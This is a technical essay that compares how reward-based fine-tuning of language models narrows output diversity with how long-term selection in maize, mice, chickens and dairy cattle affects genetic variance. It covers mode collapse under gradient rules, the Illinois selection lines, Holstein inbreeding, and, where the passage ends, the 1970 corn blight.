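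Variance in a score is only one kind of diversity, so the first row of the table does not rule out losses of other kinds. Suppose a model has 1,000 equally likely answers with bell-shaped scores. If tuning uses the score as the reward and raises the mean score by one standard deviation, the variance of the scores stays about the same, but the effective number of answers falls to roughly 370.

The number of high-scoring answers is also limited. The best of 1,000 answers is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. If β is so low that the formula predicts a rise of 5 standard deviations, the model will instead put most of its probability on a few top answers. The bell curve is an idealization, like the assumption of infinitely many genes in the infinitesimal model.

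### Two rules for changing the probabilities

In practice, training can narrow a model more than the optimum requires. GX-Chen and colleagues rewarded a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, for answering with either 1 or 2. Both answers earned the same reward, so the optimum keeps the model's original ratio of 1s to 2s. Yet in all but one of the ordinary runs, across several penalty weights, the model ended up giving only one answer, usually 1, which the base model already favored. This narrowing must come from how training changes the probabilities along the way.

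Theorists study two idealized rules. *Natural gradient* training measures the size of a step by how much the output probabilities change, and it gives the replicator equation. Under this rule, the logarithm of the ratio between two answers changes at a rate equal to their reward gap, so two equally good answers keep their ratio. The solution is

share at time t ∝ starting share × exp(reward × t).

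This is the KL-penalized optimum with β = 1/t and the starting model as the reference. Stopping an unpenalized run early therefore has the same effect as adding a penalty, and training longer is like lowering β.

The other rule is plain gradient ascent on the *logits*, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities with a function called softmax. Each logit then changes at the rate

probability × (reward − average reward),

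as derived both by Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, and by Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. The probability at the front gives an advantage to whichever good answer is already ahead. It turns up in more of the training samples, so training reinforces it more often.

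### Three answers worked through

Suppose answers A and B both receive a reward of 1 and answer C receives 0, with starting probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The average reward is 0.8, so A and B are each 0.2 above average and C is 0.8 below. A's logit rises at a rate of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 and B's at 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, while C's falls at 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. A therefore becomes more likely relative to B, even though both receive the same reward.

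When C has fallen to 1%, A has 78% and B has 21%. Under the natural gradient, A would have 62% and B 37%, the same 5-to-3 ratio as at the start.

Sinha and colleagues say collapse under this kind of training is inevitable and exponential, even when rewards are equal. The example supports only part of that claim, because the leading answer gains its advantage only when there is a worse answer. Without C, every answer would earn exactly the average reward, so all the updates would be zero and the probabilities of A and B would not change.

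With C present, B eventually disappears. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that the ratio between two equally good answers keeps growing whenever one starts ahead, but they leave open whether the weaker one vanishes. It does in this example because two quantities stay constant, the sum of the three logits and the difference between exp(−logit) for B and for A. C's logit falls without limit, so the sum of A's and B's logits must rise without limit. The constant difference puts a ceiling on B's logit, so only A's can rise without limit. The same reasoning holds for any number of answers, as long as one of the best starts ahead of the others and at least one answer is worse.

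But the collapse is slow, because the average reward approaches 1 as C disappears, and the updates to A and B shrink. The ratio of A to B is 3.75 to 1 when C reaches 1%, after about 63 units of time. It reaches 10 to 1 after about 640 units and 100 to 1 after about 70,000. The ratio therefore grows roughly with the square root of time, whereas under exponential growth each tenfold increase would take equally long.

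The exponential claim seems to come from mixing up the two rules. In their abstract, Sinha and colleagues state that the log-ratio of two outcomes changes in proportion to their reward difference. This is the natural-gradient law, under which outcomes with equal rewards don't diverge. Their theorem instead gives the softmax law, which favors the more likely of the two. A KL penalty also changes the end point, although they present collapse as independent of regularization. If the starting model is the reference, the penalized optimum keeps A and B at 5 to 3.

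Their experiment does show that an initial advantage can matter a great deal. On a small grid, 35 paths led to one outcome and 7 to another, and both outcomes earned the same reward. A policy that chose evenly among the 42 paths would reach the first outcome 83% of the time. After the policy was trained with GRPO and a bonus for varied output, nearly 100% of its samples reached the first outcome, although it had found both early in training.

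### Differences between algorithms and the role of chance

The tuning algorithm affects what happens to equally good answers. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* compares idealized versions of three algorithms. GRPO preserves the ratio of A to B on average. With STaR, the log-ratio of A to B grows at a rate equal to the difference between their shares of the correct answers. This difference is 0.25 at the start of the example above and approaches 1 as A takes over, so B's share eventually shrinks exponentially. Direct preference optimization pulls the two toward equal probability, though random noise can still let one of them dominate. The STaR result depends on how the paper models the method, because refitting a model exactly to all of its correct answers would keep the ratio at 5 to 3.

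Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, find instead that GRPO favors whichever correct answer is already more common. The two papers disagree because *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* assumes natural-gradient steps, while Lochab and colleagues assume ordinary gradient steps on a softmax. Real training matches neither assumption exactly, because each update changes weights that the model uses for every answer.

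Lochab and colleagues also point out that a reward for correctness does not favor variety. A model that always gives the same correct answer gets the same reward as one that spreads its probability over all the correct answers. In their toy model, which had three correct answers and no KL penalty, a correct answer that started ahead took over. When all the answers started out equally likely, one still took over, but chance determined which. A small training batch always contains a few more copies of one answer than of another, and the updates amplify the difference.

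Once an answer is rare, training has few chances to reinforce it. With 16 samples per prompt, an answer with 1% probability appears in about 15% of batches, and one with 0.1% probability appears in fewer than 2%. When an answer doesn't appear, it loses probability to the correct answers that do.

This resembles genetic drift, except that in standard breeding theory a variant gains no advantage from being common. If two variants have the same effect on weight, selection increases both in proportion, and only chance changes their relative frequency. Plain gradient ascent also systematically favors whichever output is already more probable, so an early lead gained by chance is more likely to become permanent.

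### Selection with and without reshuffling

The biggest difference from breeding appears when selection is repeated. The comparison below is an original calculation using breeding theory's recursion for the Bulmer effect. In both columns, each round keeps the best 20% by a fully heritable score, meaning one passed on without noise. The bred population mates at random and follows the infinitesimal model. The generator is a model whose scores follow a normal distribution, which its developers refit to the selected outputs after each round, with no reference model to limit the change.

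| Round | Variance in the bred population | Variance in the generator |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 61% | 22% |
| 2 | 57% | 5% |
| 3 | 56% | 1% |
| Many | 56% | 0% |

Selection removes a fraction k = 0.78 of the variance each time. For the generator nothing replaces it, so the variance is multiplied by 0.22 in every round. In the bred population, as in the chicken flock, half of the remaining variance carries over and reshuffling adds half of the original variance, so the next round starts with

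½ × 0.22 × current variance + ½ × original variance.

This settles at 1 ÷ (1 + k), or 56%.

The loss of variance also limits progress. The bred population gains 1.40 standard deviations in the first round, and its gain per round eventually settles at about 1.05. The generator's gains shrink so quickly that they never add up to more than 2.6 standard deviations.

Noise in the score slows the loss of variance but doesn't stop it. With the heritability of 0.4 from the chicken example, the generator's variance falls to 69%, 52% and 41% of its starting value in the first three rounds, while the flock's variance levels off at 79%.

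Refitting a normal distribution in each round also affects the result. The best 20% of a normal distribution have a sharp lower edge and a long upper tail, and refitting cuts that tail short. If the generator instead reproduced the selected outputs exactly, three rounds would keep the top 0.8% of the original outputs, and the variance would fall to 22%, 13% and 9% of its original value after successive rounds. A breeder who could copy the selected animals exactly instead of mating them would get the same figures.

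A generator can also reshuffle features itself if it fails to learn which ones go together. A story generator might pick the opening, the setting and many other details independently. Selection might then favor stories that combine a weak opening with a strong setting, or the reverse. If the generator were refitted only to how often each detail occurs in the selected stories, it would lose those pairings and mix the details freely again, much as random mating does with genes. Language models choose each word based on all the words before it, so they can learn such pairings and lose the variance that free mixing would restore.

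## Long-running selection experiments in plants and animals

Long experiments have often contradicted the simple prediction that strict selection in a small closed population soon uses up the useful variation and stops progress. Douhard et al. (2021) report in *How much energetic trade‐offs limit selection?* that most vertebrate experiments of more than 30 generations showed no limit to growth, egg production or litter size. Their examples include quail, turkeys, rabbits and pigs. Some lines in other experiments stopped responding, but several of those still had genetic variance.

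### The Illinois maize lines

In 1896 the chemist Cyril Hopkins began selecting maize for kernel composition at the University of Illinois. *Phenotypic Response to Selection for Protein in Maize Kernels* (Heller, 2018) describes how he measured 163 ears of a variety called Burr's White. He started one line from the 24 ears with the most protein, another from the 24 with the most oil, and two more from the 12 lowest in protein and the 12 lowest in oil. Each year since, the experimenters have analyzed individual ears and replanted seed from roughly the best fifth, most recently 12 ears out of 60.

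The lines passed through a narrow bottleneck. By the 17th generation, each line traced back to a single founding ear, although many plants had supplied the pollen. Dudley (2007), in *From Means to QTL*, reports inbreeding above 0.8 in all four lines by generation 70. That corresponds to an average effective population size of at most 22, and drift at that rate would leave less than a fifth of the starting variance.

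Burr's White, the original population, averaged 4.7% oil and 10.9% protein, according to the experimenters' table in *Illinois chemical strains*. *Recurrent Selection for Transgene Activity Levels in Maize Results in Proxy Selection* gives rounded figures for the lines after 100 generations. The last column below expresses the changes in standard deviations of the original population, using Dudley's figures for generation 61. At generation 61, the two oil lines were 14 percentage points (34 standard deviations) apart, and the two protein lines were 20 points (19 standard deviations) apart.

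| Line | 1896 | After 100 generations | Change in starting standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| High oil | 4.7% | 20% | +37 |
| Low oil | 4.7% | 1% | −9 |
| High protein | 10.9% | 32% | +20 |
| Low protein | 10.9% | 4% | −7 |

The high-oil line seems to have passed Robertson's limit. It gained 0.22 points of oil per generation over the first nine generations. With an effective population size of 22, the limit is 44 times that early rate, or about 10 points, but the line gained about 15. The early rate has a standard error of 0.07, so the true excess could be small. Even so, a line this inbred should have had little genetic variation left, and it was still gaining 0.16 points per generation between generations 59 and 100.

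This happened even though heritability had fallen sharply. Dudley reports that the selected ears passed on a share of 0.50 of their advantage to the next generation at the start, but only 0.08 after generation 59. Dividing the response by that share suggests that the selected ears were about 0.4 points above the line's average in the early years and about 2 points above it later. As the average rose, the ears became more varied in absolute terms, so the best fifth stood further above the rest.

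### Plateaus and reversed selection

Neither low line made progress after generation 76. The low-oil line had so little oil that the experimenters' method could no longer detect it, and seed from both lines germinated poorly. Hill presumes that the low-protein line had reached the minimum protein for a viable seed.

Dudley wrote in 2007 that the high lines had reached no limit, but Heller's later records give that claim less support. The high-oil line had 21.8% oil in 2000 and 20.6% in 2010, when the experimenters last grew it. The yearly averages of the high-protein line have been flat since 1978. These averages also depend on the weather, the soil and the measuring instrument, so trials that grow old and new seed side by side are more reliable. In those trials, the high-protein line rose from 22.8% protein at generation 67 to 26.9% at generation 99. Those generations span the mid-1960s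 to about 2000, so the trials don't show when the rise ended.

A plateau does not show whether heritable variance remains, so after 48 generations the experimenters took seed from each line and began selecting in the opposite direction. The reversed high-protein line fell almost to the level of the low-protein line within 31 generations. The reversed low-protein line rose more slowly, but by 2015 it had reached 17.6% protein and was still rising. *Heterosis and Hybrid Crop Breeding* calls the response of both reversed low lines rapid. This overstates the response for oil, since Dudley reports little progress in the reversed low-oil line after two rounds.

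When the experimenters gave up on the low-protein line after 93 generations, they started another reversed line from it, but this time 16 generations of selection for more protein produced no increase. Protein then jumped in a single generation, which Heller attributes to a mix-up of seed or pollen. The low-protein line therefore had usable variance at generation 48 and very little by about generation 90, although its average had hardly changed for much of that time.

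In the high-protein line, by contrast, protein had stopped rising, but selection could still lower it. Heller describes two reversed lines, started from the 100th generation and selected for lower protein. In 2015 the experimenters grew several generations in the same season. Plants from the 100th-generation seed averaged 29.2% protein, the line still selected upward 26.8%, and one of the reversed lines 24.8%. The other reversed line had dropped to 13.7%, but its DNA suggests an accidental cross with the older reversed line.

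### Mice and chickens

Careau, Wolak and colleagues (2013), in *Limits to Behavioral Evolution*, analyzed an experiment in which selection clearly reached a limit. The experimenters bred four lines of mice for running long distances on a wheel and kept four unselected lines as controls. The data cover 31 generations and nearly 18,000 mice. The selected lines came to run 2.5 to 3 times as far as the controls, but most stopped improving around generation 20.

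The selected lines had less additive variance than the controls, but Careau and colleagues found the difference too small to explain the plateau. They also checked whether the best runners had smaller litters, which would have suggested that natural selection was opposing the experimenters' selection, and found no sign of this. In the first ten generations, however, genes that made a mouse run more became associated with maternal effects that made its offspring run less. The four lines also reached different plateaus, and a rare variant that halves the muscle mass of the hind legs spread in two of them and became fixed in one. With only one selected line, the experimenters could have mistaken these chance outcomes for general effects of selection.

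Drift cannot explain the plateau either. Inbreeding reached 0.38 by generation 31, which implies an effective size of about 33, so drift would have left roughly three-quarters of the variance at generation 20. The mice had a larger effective size than the maize but stopped responding much sooner. None of these experiments varied population size alone, so they can't show how much a larger population would have helped.

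For other mouse experiments, Careau and colleagues cite estimates of the change in genetic variance that range from a fall of 83% to a rise of 99%, all from lines that were still responding to selection. They also describe an experiment from the 1950s in which the response to selection on body weight stalled after about 22 generations because fertility and the survival of the young had declined. In that case natural selection did oppose the breeder, so the response could stop while genetic variance remained.

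The longest mouse selection experiment has run for more than 140 generations. According to *Genomic characterization of the world's longest selection experiment in mouse*, it has produced two lines with more than 20 pups per litter, two lines of giants and one of long-distance runners. Sequencing 25 animals per line showed that the lines are very distinct, while an animal's two copies of a gene are often identical, which means that much of the remaining variety is between the lines.

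In one selection experiment on chickens, one trait may have lost its variance while another kept improving. Lin, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *Heritability and Genetic Correlation of Age at First Egg and Egg Number*, studied four Taiwanese lines selected for body weight and egg number over 18 generations. Body weight at 16 weeks rose by 40–79%. The heritability of egg number began at 0.35–0.65, but by the last two generations it was statistically indistinguishable from zero in three of the four lines. Inbreeding had reached 30–35% by then. The heritability estimates fluctuated considerably between stages, so this does not prove that the variance was gone.

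### Sources of continued response

Many genes of small effect explain much of the Illinois response. After crossing the high- and low-oil lines, researchers found at least 50 regions of the genome that affect oil content, and *Quantitative Genetics in the Genomics Era* notes that none accounted for more than 2% of the difference between the lines. Dudley estimates that the high-oil variants made up only about a quarter of the gene copies in Burr's White. Selection can increase the variance from such variants at first, because a gene's contribution to the variance is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the variant's frequency. That contribution grows by a third as the variant rises from 25% to 50%.

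Mating reshuffles these variants, and repeated selection can gradually combine them in a plant that no breeder could find by searching the original population. If 50 unlinked genes each had a high-oil variant at a frequency of 25%, the chance of finding all 50 in one pollen grain would be about 1 in 10³⁰. When researchers crossed the Illinois high- and low-oil lines and let the descendants mate at random, the genetic variance fell. One would expect this if selection had gathered high-oil variants into blocks on the same chromosomes and random mating then broke some of the blocks up.

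New mutation is harder to separate from the founders' variation in the Illinois experiment because no seed of the original Burr's White population is available for comparison. Hill concludes that most of the response came from the founders' variation but that mutation must have supplied some of it. Starting with inbred stock can isolate mutation better because inbreeding removes most of the original variation. *Standing variation and new mutations both contribute to a fast response* describes an experiment that selected inbred maize for flowering time. One variant with a large effect had survived the inbreeding, and selection fixed it. The response continued steadily across generations, probably because new mutations kept adding variance. The evidence from flour beetles is weaker because the experimenters started with mixed stock. After 130 generations, selection for heavier pupae still worked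 and genetic variance had declined only slightly. *Dearth of polymorphism associated with a sustained response to selection* presents new mutations as the best explanation.

Dudley thinks that interactions between genes also helped. A variant that does nothing in one genetic background may have a large effect in another, so changes at some genes can make old variants at other genes useful. Crosses between the high- and low-oil lines had less oil than the average of their parents, but crosses between the high-oil line and its reversed offshoot had more. If low oil were simply dominant, both kinds of cross should have fallen below the average. But Hill reports that the genes found in the later oil cross acted almost independently of one another, so it is unclear how much interactions contributed.

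Part of the response may have come from a change in growing conditions rather than from new or hidden variance. The experimenters first applied nitrogen fertilizer in generation 53, and the high-protein line's gain then rose from 0.14 to 0.26 points per generation. Dudley suggests that plants with variants for high protein could not show their advantage until they had enough nitrogen. The mouse experiment could correct for such changes by comparing each selected line with the controls in the same generation, but the original Illinois lines had neither unselected controls nor replicates.

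### Fifty simulated generations

Simulations let researchers track every gene variant and change one cause at a time. In *The long-term effects of genomic selection* (2022), Wientjes, Bijma and colleagues simulated a livestock population of 1,000 animals per generation, with 2,000 genes affecting the selected trait at the start. In each generation, they selected the best 20% of each sex, 100 males and 100 females, and gave each pair ten offspring. They ran each simulation for 50 generations and repeated it 20 times.

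They compared selection on an animal's own performance (phenotypic selection), on a BLUP score that also used its pedigree, and on a genomic score. The table gives approximate results for a trait whose genes act independently, with the animal's own record included in the genomic score.

| Selection on | Accuracy in first generation | Genetic variance left after 50 generations | Fall in the number of genes still varying |
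|---|---|---|---|
| Own performance | 0.62 | 40% | 20% |
| Pedigree score | 0.74 | 25% | Almost 50% |
| Genomic score | 0.83 | Under 20% | 42% |

When Wientjes and colleagues chose parents at random, genetic variance stayed about the same because mutation replaced what drift removed. Selection therefore caused most of the loss in the selected populations, and little of that loss came from the reversible Bulmer effect.

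Genomic selection made the fastest progress at first under all the genetic assumptions. Phenotypic selection started slowly but kept considerably more variance than genomic or pedigree selection, and by generation 50 it had overtaken pedigree selection in every case. Phenotypic selection overtook genomic selection with own records only when Wientjes and colleagues added interactions between genes, using a network modeled on yeast.

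Interactions made the genomic scores less accurate because a variant's effect depended on which other variants were common, and selection kept changing which ones were. After 50 generations of genomic selection, the correlation between the variants' current and original effects was 0.45. The scores relied partly on records from the previous three generations, so they were always somewhat out of date, whereas an animal's own performance reflects the current effects of its genes.

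Pedigree selection favored whole families and eliminated more variants than genomic selection, which kept more but at lower frequencies. If breeders could fix every good variant remaining after generation 50, the further gain would be about 6–8% larger in the genomic populations than in the pedigree ones. Total variance was a poor guide to this remaining potential, because it was slightly higher under pedigree selection.

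Wientjes and colleagues acknowledge that their populations lost more variance than real ones usually do. The simulated genome was only about a third as long as that of typical livestock, so selection on one gene may have affected more of its neighbors. They also compared the methods per generation, although genomic selection lets dairy breeders use much younger parents and so fit more generations into a decade. The long-run disadvantage of genomic selection also came partly from the scoring model. When the model accounted for dominance, meaning interactions between the two copies of the same gene, genomic selection roughly matched phenotypic selection after 50 generations, even with the yeast-like network.

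## Records from commercial livestock and crops

Commercial breeding records cover far more animals than any experiment, but they include no unselected control lines, and breeders often change what they select for. The records also seem to conflict. Inbreeding has accelerated in Holstein dairy cattle and slowed in American Angus beef cattle. One line of meat chickens kept its genetic variance in body weight through 39 generations of selection, and new crop varieties did not become steadily more alike during the twentieth century. Part of the apparent conflict arises because the records describe different kinds of diversity, and because some give rates per year and others per generation.

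### Census size and effective size in Holstein cattle

Farmers keep Holsteins in more than 150 countries, yet *Genomic diversity and population structure analysis* lists effective sizes of only 49 to 127 for six national populations. France had about 2.4 million Holstein cows in 2018. *The impact of genomic selection on genetic diversity and genetic gain* (Doublet, Croiseau and colleagues, 2019) gives the effective size of the French Holstein population as 96 (the paper's sentence on cow numbers lists the breeds in the wrong order). This population therefore loses diversity about as fast as an idealized herd of 48 bulls and 48 cows.

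The gap is so large because artificial insemination lets one bull father tens of thousands of calves, far more than he could by natural mating. A large population alone offers little protection against inbreeding. *Opportunities of Genomics for the Use of Semen Cryo-Conserved in Gene Banks* (Oldenbroek and Windig, 2022) describes a comparison of Jersey cattle on the island of Jersey with Jerseys elsewhere, mainly in the United States. The two populations had similar levels of inbreeding despite their very different sizes. Several native Swiss breeds had less inbreeding than more widely used breeds, which the researchers attributed to natural mating.

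Sire lines have narrowed even further. According to The Bullvine, a dairy trade publication, the direct male line of every Holstein bull now used for insemination leads back to one of two bulls born in the 1960s, Chief and Elevation. These bulls also have other male ancestors. Ten generations back, a bull's pedigree has 512 places for male ancestors, and the direct male line fills one of them. Only the Y chromosome follows that line intact, so the record shows a severe loss of variety in Y chromosomes but gives little information about the rest of the genome.

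### A lethal variant from a popular sire

The Holstein bull Pawnee Farm Arlinda Chief had more than 16,000 daughters and carried one defective copy of APAF1, a gene embryos need to develop. A calf with one defective copy is healthy, but an embryo with two dies. Adams, Sonstegard and colleagues (2016) traced the defect to Chief in *Identification of a nonsense mutation in APAF1*. Among 246,773 Holsteins with DNA tests, they found 5,299 with one defective copy and none with two. If embryos with two copies survived, random mating would have produced about 28 such animals.

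Adams and colleagues estimate that the variant caused 525,000 spontaneous abortions worldwide over 35 years, at a cost of about $420 million, or $800 per lost pregnancy. Farmers had little chance of noticing, because the losses were rare and an early loss looks much like a failure to conceive. When 8% of Holsteins were carriers, 0.64% of random matings would pair two carriers, and a quarter of those embryos would die, which is one pregnancy in 625.

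Chief ranked high because breeders scored bulls on their daughters' milk. *The Atlantic* reported in 2016 that using his semen instead of an average bull's had added an estimated $30 billion in milk production over the same period. On those figures he was still a good choice, and the harm came from using him so heavily that his descendants kept mating with one another. After researchers found the variant, breeders could test for it, and the share of carriers fell to 2% by 2015. The defect involves one gene among thousands, so a genome-wide average would not have revealed it.

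### Rates per year and per generation

The inbreeding rate per generation equals the rate per year multiplied by the average age of parents when their offspring are born. Effective population size depends on the rate per generation, so it can rise when parents breed younger, even if the breed loses diversity just as fast each year.

Rodríguez-Ramilo, Fernández and colleagues (2015), in *Genome-Wide Estimates of Coancestry, Inbreeding and Effective Population Size*, found that inbreeding in Spanish Holsteins rose steadily by about 0.16% a year, while the average age of parents fell from 5.1 years in 1960–1979 to 3.3 years in 2000–2013. The rate per generation therefore dropped from about 0.8% to 0.5%, and the estimated effective size rose from 61–65 to 95–101, even though inbreeding increased by the same amount per decade in both periods.

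VanRaden's *Genomic Tools to Improve Progress and Preserve Variation for Future Generations* reports that the average inbreeding level of US Holstein cows was 4.6% in 2000, 5.6% in 2009 and 6.6% in 2015. Inbreeding rose by about 0.17 percentage points a year between 2009 and 2015, close to the 0.16 points a year of 1985–2000, so at first genomic selection only restored the earlier pace among cows. By 2025 the average for Holstein females was 10.9%, according to US Council on Dairy Cattle Breeding figures quoted in *Episode 319* of The Moos Room, a University of Minnesota podcast. If the two series use the same scale, inbreeding rose by about 0.43 points a year after 2015. The scales may differ, because estimates depend on how far back the pedigree goes and whether they use DNA data.

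The Bullvine reports that inbreeding averaged 9.99% in Canadian Holstein heifers born in 2024 and had risen by 0.25 percentage points a year since 2010. In Jerseys, it rose by 0.11 points a year. The article calls the figure genomic, but the *Inbreeding Update* (2022) from Lactanet, which publishes these statistics, describes a calculation from registrations and pedigrees.

Breeders have little short-term reason to stop. According to estimates collected by The Bullvine, each additional point of inbreeding lowers milk yield by roughly 80 to 108 pounds per lactation, so a yearly rise of 0.25 points lowers it by 20 to 27 pounds. In Hoard's Dairyman, the geneticist John Cole argues that yearly progress on the net merit index more than offsets such losses. This may well be true of the average cow, but it leaves out the variation that later selection would need.

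### Dutch and Flemish bulls

Doekes, Veerkamp and colleagues (2018), in *Trends in genome-wide and region-specific genetic diversity*, studied 6,280 Holstein bulls and found that inbreeding per generation increased after the Dutch-Flemish breeding program adopted genomic selection. The method had been expected to reduce it by distinguishing between full siblings. For bulls born in 2011–2015, just after the change, inbreeding rose per generation by 1.8% when calculated from pedigrees, 2.1% from long stretches of DNA that are identical on both chromosomes, and 2.8% marker by marker.

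The effective size of 69–102 that reviews often quote from the same study covers the whole period from 1986 to 2015. The three later rates imply effective sizes of about 28, 24 and 18 (the study prints these in reverse order). These sizes reflect the pace over five years, only one or two generations, rather than the long-run size of the breed. All three rates are still well above the 0.5–1% per generation that the study gives as the recommended range for livestock.

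The gap between the pedigree and marker figures probably arose because the program limited relatedness in the pedigree but chose bulls on scores calculated from markers. A bull could be distantly related to the others in the pedigree and still share many of the same favored stretches of DNA. *Inbreeding and runs of homozygosity before and after genomic selection* (Forutan, Ansari Mahyari and colleagues, 2018) reports a simulation in which true inbreeding reached 41% after 60 generations of genomic selection, while the pedigree estimate was only 18%. Pedigree calculations assume that a parent is equally likely to pass on either copy of a gene, but selection makes one copy more common, along with the DNA near it on the chromosome.

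Doekes and colleagues call the rise per generation rather unexpected. One cause they propose is the *reference population*, the animals whose measured traits breeders use to estimate marker effects. Scores are more accurate for candidates with close relatives in that group, so those candidates are more likely to stand out at a young age. Breeders then keep selecting from families they already know well. In a later study of the same breed, *Genomic selection and inbreeding and kinship in Dutch-Flemish Holstein Friesian cattle*, the rates for cows in 2009–2017 were 0.79–1.14%, apparently also per generation, which is lower than for bulls.

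Inbreeding in the Dutch-Flemish bulls had stopped rising for a while around 2000, and fell slightly between 2001 and 2005. Around that time, breeders widened the program's selection index, adding udder health, fertility and conformation to milk and longevity. Milk production's share of the weight fell from 67% in 1999 to 58% in 2003 and 26% by 2012. Bulls from different families could now rank near the top. The change also reversed the direction of selection at many genes. Between most consecutive five-year periods, variants that had become more common tended to keep spreading, but between 1996–2000 and 2001–2005 they tended slightly to become rarer.

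### French dairy breeds and American Angus

Doublet and colleagues compared three French dairy breeds before and after genomic selection, using bulls born in 2005–2010 and in 2012–2015. *Trends in genetic diversity and the effect of inbreeding* (Lozada-Soto, Maltecca and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar comparison for American Angus cattle born in 2000–2009 and 2010–2017. The table gives the pedigree-based inbreeding rates from both studies. The Angus rates per generation are derived from the published effective population sizes, and the later Montbéliarde rate per generation is derived from the yearly rate.

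| Population | Per year, before → after | Per generation, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| French Holstein bulls | 0.09% → 0.49% | 0.46% → 1.39% |
| Normande bulls | 0.06% → 0.19% | 0.34% → 0.70% |
| Montbéliarde bulls | 0.09% → 0.11% | 0.52% → about 0.4% |
| Angus sires | 0.14% → 0.05% | 0.70% → 0.27% |
| Angus dams | 0.22% → 0.03% | 1.22% → 0.16% |

Among French Holsteins, the yearly rate of inbreeding rose by a factor of about 5.6. Younger parents account for a factor of about 1.8, and the remaining factor of three comes from more inbreeding in each generation. The later rate implies an effective population size of about 36, far below the 96 quoted for the breed as a whole.

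Doublet and colleagues report in their summary no significant change for the Normande and Montbéliarde, which breeders manage within France. This is true of their DNA-based measure, but the Normande's inbreeding rate measured by pedigree roughly tripled, a statistically significant increase, though it stayed below 1% per generation. After 2012, inbreeding from ancestors in the last five generations fell in both breeds while it rose in the Holstein.

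Doublet and colleagues attribute the difference to the heavy use of a few elite Holstein bulls, many of them grandsons of the same American sires. The effective number of Holstein bulls was 13% of the actual number, compared with 28% for the Montbéliarde and 35% for the Normande. Faster genetic progress does not explain the difference, since yearly progress increased less in the Holstein (33%) than in the Montbéliarde (50%) or the Normande (71%).

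Genomic selection speeds up beef breeding less than dairy breeding. Dairy breeders used to wait years for the milk records of a bull's daughters. DNA scores removed that wait and roughly halved the age of Holstein parents. Angus breeders can weigh a bull himself when he is young, so the average age of the sires' parents fell by only 5%. Cheap DNA testing also gave Angus breeders many more candidates, which may have let them choose from more families.

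The Angus improvement is less certain than it appears in the table. The DNA-based measures show a smaller fall among dams and no clear change among sires. Lozada-Soto and colleagues had DNA data for about 12,000 parents born before genomic selection and 149,000 born after it. They warn that owners may have tested an unrepresentative group of animals in the early years, in which case part of the apparent gain in diversity comes from a change in which animals were tested. The American Angus Association supplied the data, and some of the researchers worked for Angus Genetics, a breeding-services company. Inbreeding also continued to rise, though more slowly. Average pedigree inbreeding was 35% higher in sires born in 2017 than in those born in 2000, and 55% higher in dams.

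### A broiler line from 1999 to 2022

Inbreeding is an indirect guide to the genetic variance that selection uses. In *Genetic Variance Estimation over Time in Broiler Breeding Programmes*, Sosa-Madrid, Maniatis and colleagues (2023) estimated the variance itself in a commercial line of broilers (meat chickens) that had been closed to outside birds. They used about 2.06 million records of weight at 35 days, covering 39 generations, and made a separate estimate for each three-year period.

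| Period | Additive variance in body weight (units of 100 g²) | Additive standard deviation | Heritability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999–2001 | 82.8 | 91 g | 0.32 |
| 2009–2011 | 109.9 | 105 g | 0.42 |
| 2020–2022 | 93.7 | 97 g | 0.36 |

Average inbreeding had reached 22% by the end, so the researchers expected drift to remove up to a fifth of the variance, and selection to remove more. They found no overall decline. Estimates for egg production also ended slightly higher than they began, though these come from only about 46,000 records and are much less precise.

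Sosa-Madrid and colleagues offer several explanations. The breeders avoid mating close relatives and keep the effective population size fairly large. Commercial poultry programs now select on 40 to 50 traits, so selection on any one of them is weaker than in an experiment. New mutations may also have replaced some of the lost variance. Hill estimated that mutation adds genetic variance equal to about 0.1% of the non-genetic variance each generation. For this line, that gives a rough total of 6 units over 39 generations, a little over a third of the loss expected from drift, so mutation at the usual rate would not offset that loss by itself.

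Some of the increase may have occurred because the birds got heavier. Their average weight rose from 1.78 kg in 1999–2001 to 2.04 kg in 2008–2010. If differences between birds grow in proportion to their weight, this alone would raise the variance by 31%. The estimated variance rose by 33% up to 2009–2011, then fell back. If the birds of 2020–2022 weighed at least 2.04 kg on average, their genetic variance divided by the square of their average weight was at least 14% below its starting value. The absolute variance still determines how many grams a breeder can gain, so the line had not become harder to improve, but the underlying genetic variety may have shrunk roughly as theory predicts.

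A population can also lose variety in combinations of traits while keeping the variance in each trait. The genetic correlation between body weight and egg production went from −0.24 to −0.45, so birds with good genes for both became rarer. If a breeder weights the two traits equally, in genetic standard deviations, this change alone reduces the variance of the combined score by 28%.

The breeding company Aviagen supplied the records, and at least two of the five researchers worked there. The company benefits if customers believe that its lines can keep improving, and outsiders cannot easily repeat the analysis. But few people outside such companies could assemble two million records from a closed line. Among other commercial populations, the paper cites losses of genetic variance in pigs, dairy sheep and a Czech cattle breed, and increases in dairy cattle and another broiler population. In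 that broiler population, the variance in body weight rose for 39 generations and declined only after the company began weighing the birds at a younger age.

### Crop varieties and the 1970 corn blight

Many modern crop varieties are nearly uniform within themselves, so researchers usually study how much varieties differ from one another. *Genetic diversity trends in twentieth century crop cultivars* (van de Wouw et al., 2010) combined 44 studies and found no substantial long-run decline in the diversity of the varieties breeders released. Diversity was 6% lower in the 1960s than in the 1950s, and it seems to have recovered after the 1970s. Wheat and other field crops showed similar trends.

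These results concern what breeders released, which can differ greatly from what farmers planted. If breeders release ten distinct varieties and farmers plant them equally, the effective number of varieties in the fields is ten. If one variety takes 91% of the land and the others take 1% each, the effective number is about 1.2, although the list of releases is the same. Comparing releases also misses the diversity lost when farmers first replaced their local varieties with bred ones.

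Varieties that differ in most of their genes can also share one dangerous feature. To produce hybrid corn, seed companies must stop the seed-bearing plants from pollinating themselves, and they once paid workers to remove the tassels by hand. By the 1960s most companies had switched to plants with *Texas cytoplasm*, which keeps them from producing usable pollen. Cytoplasm is the part of a cell outside the nucleus, and a corn plant inherits it almost entirely from its seed-bearing parent. Companies bred this cytoplasm into many different hybrids, and by 1970 about 85% of US corn carried it.

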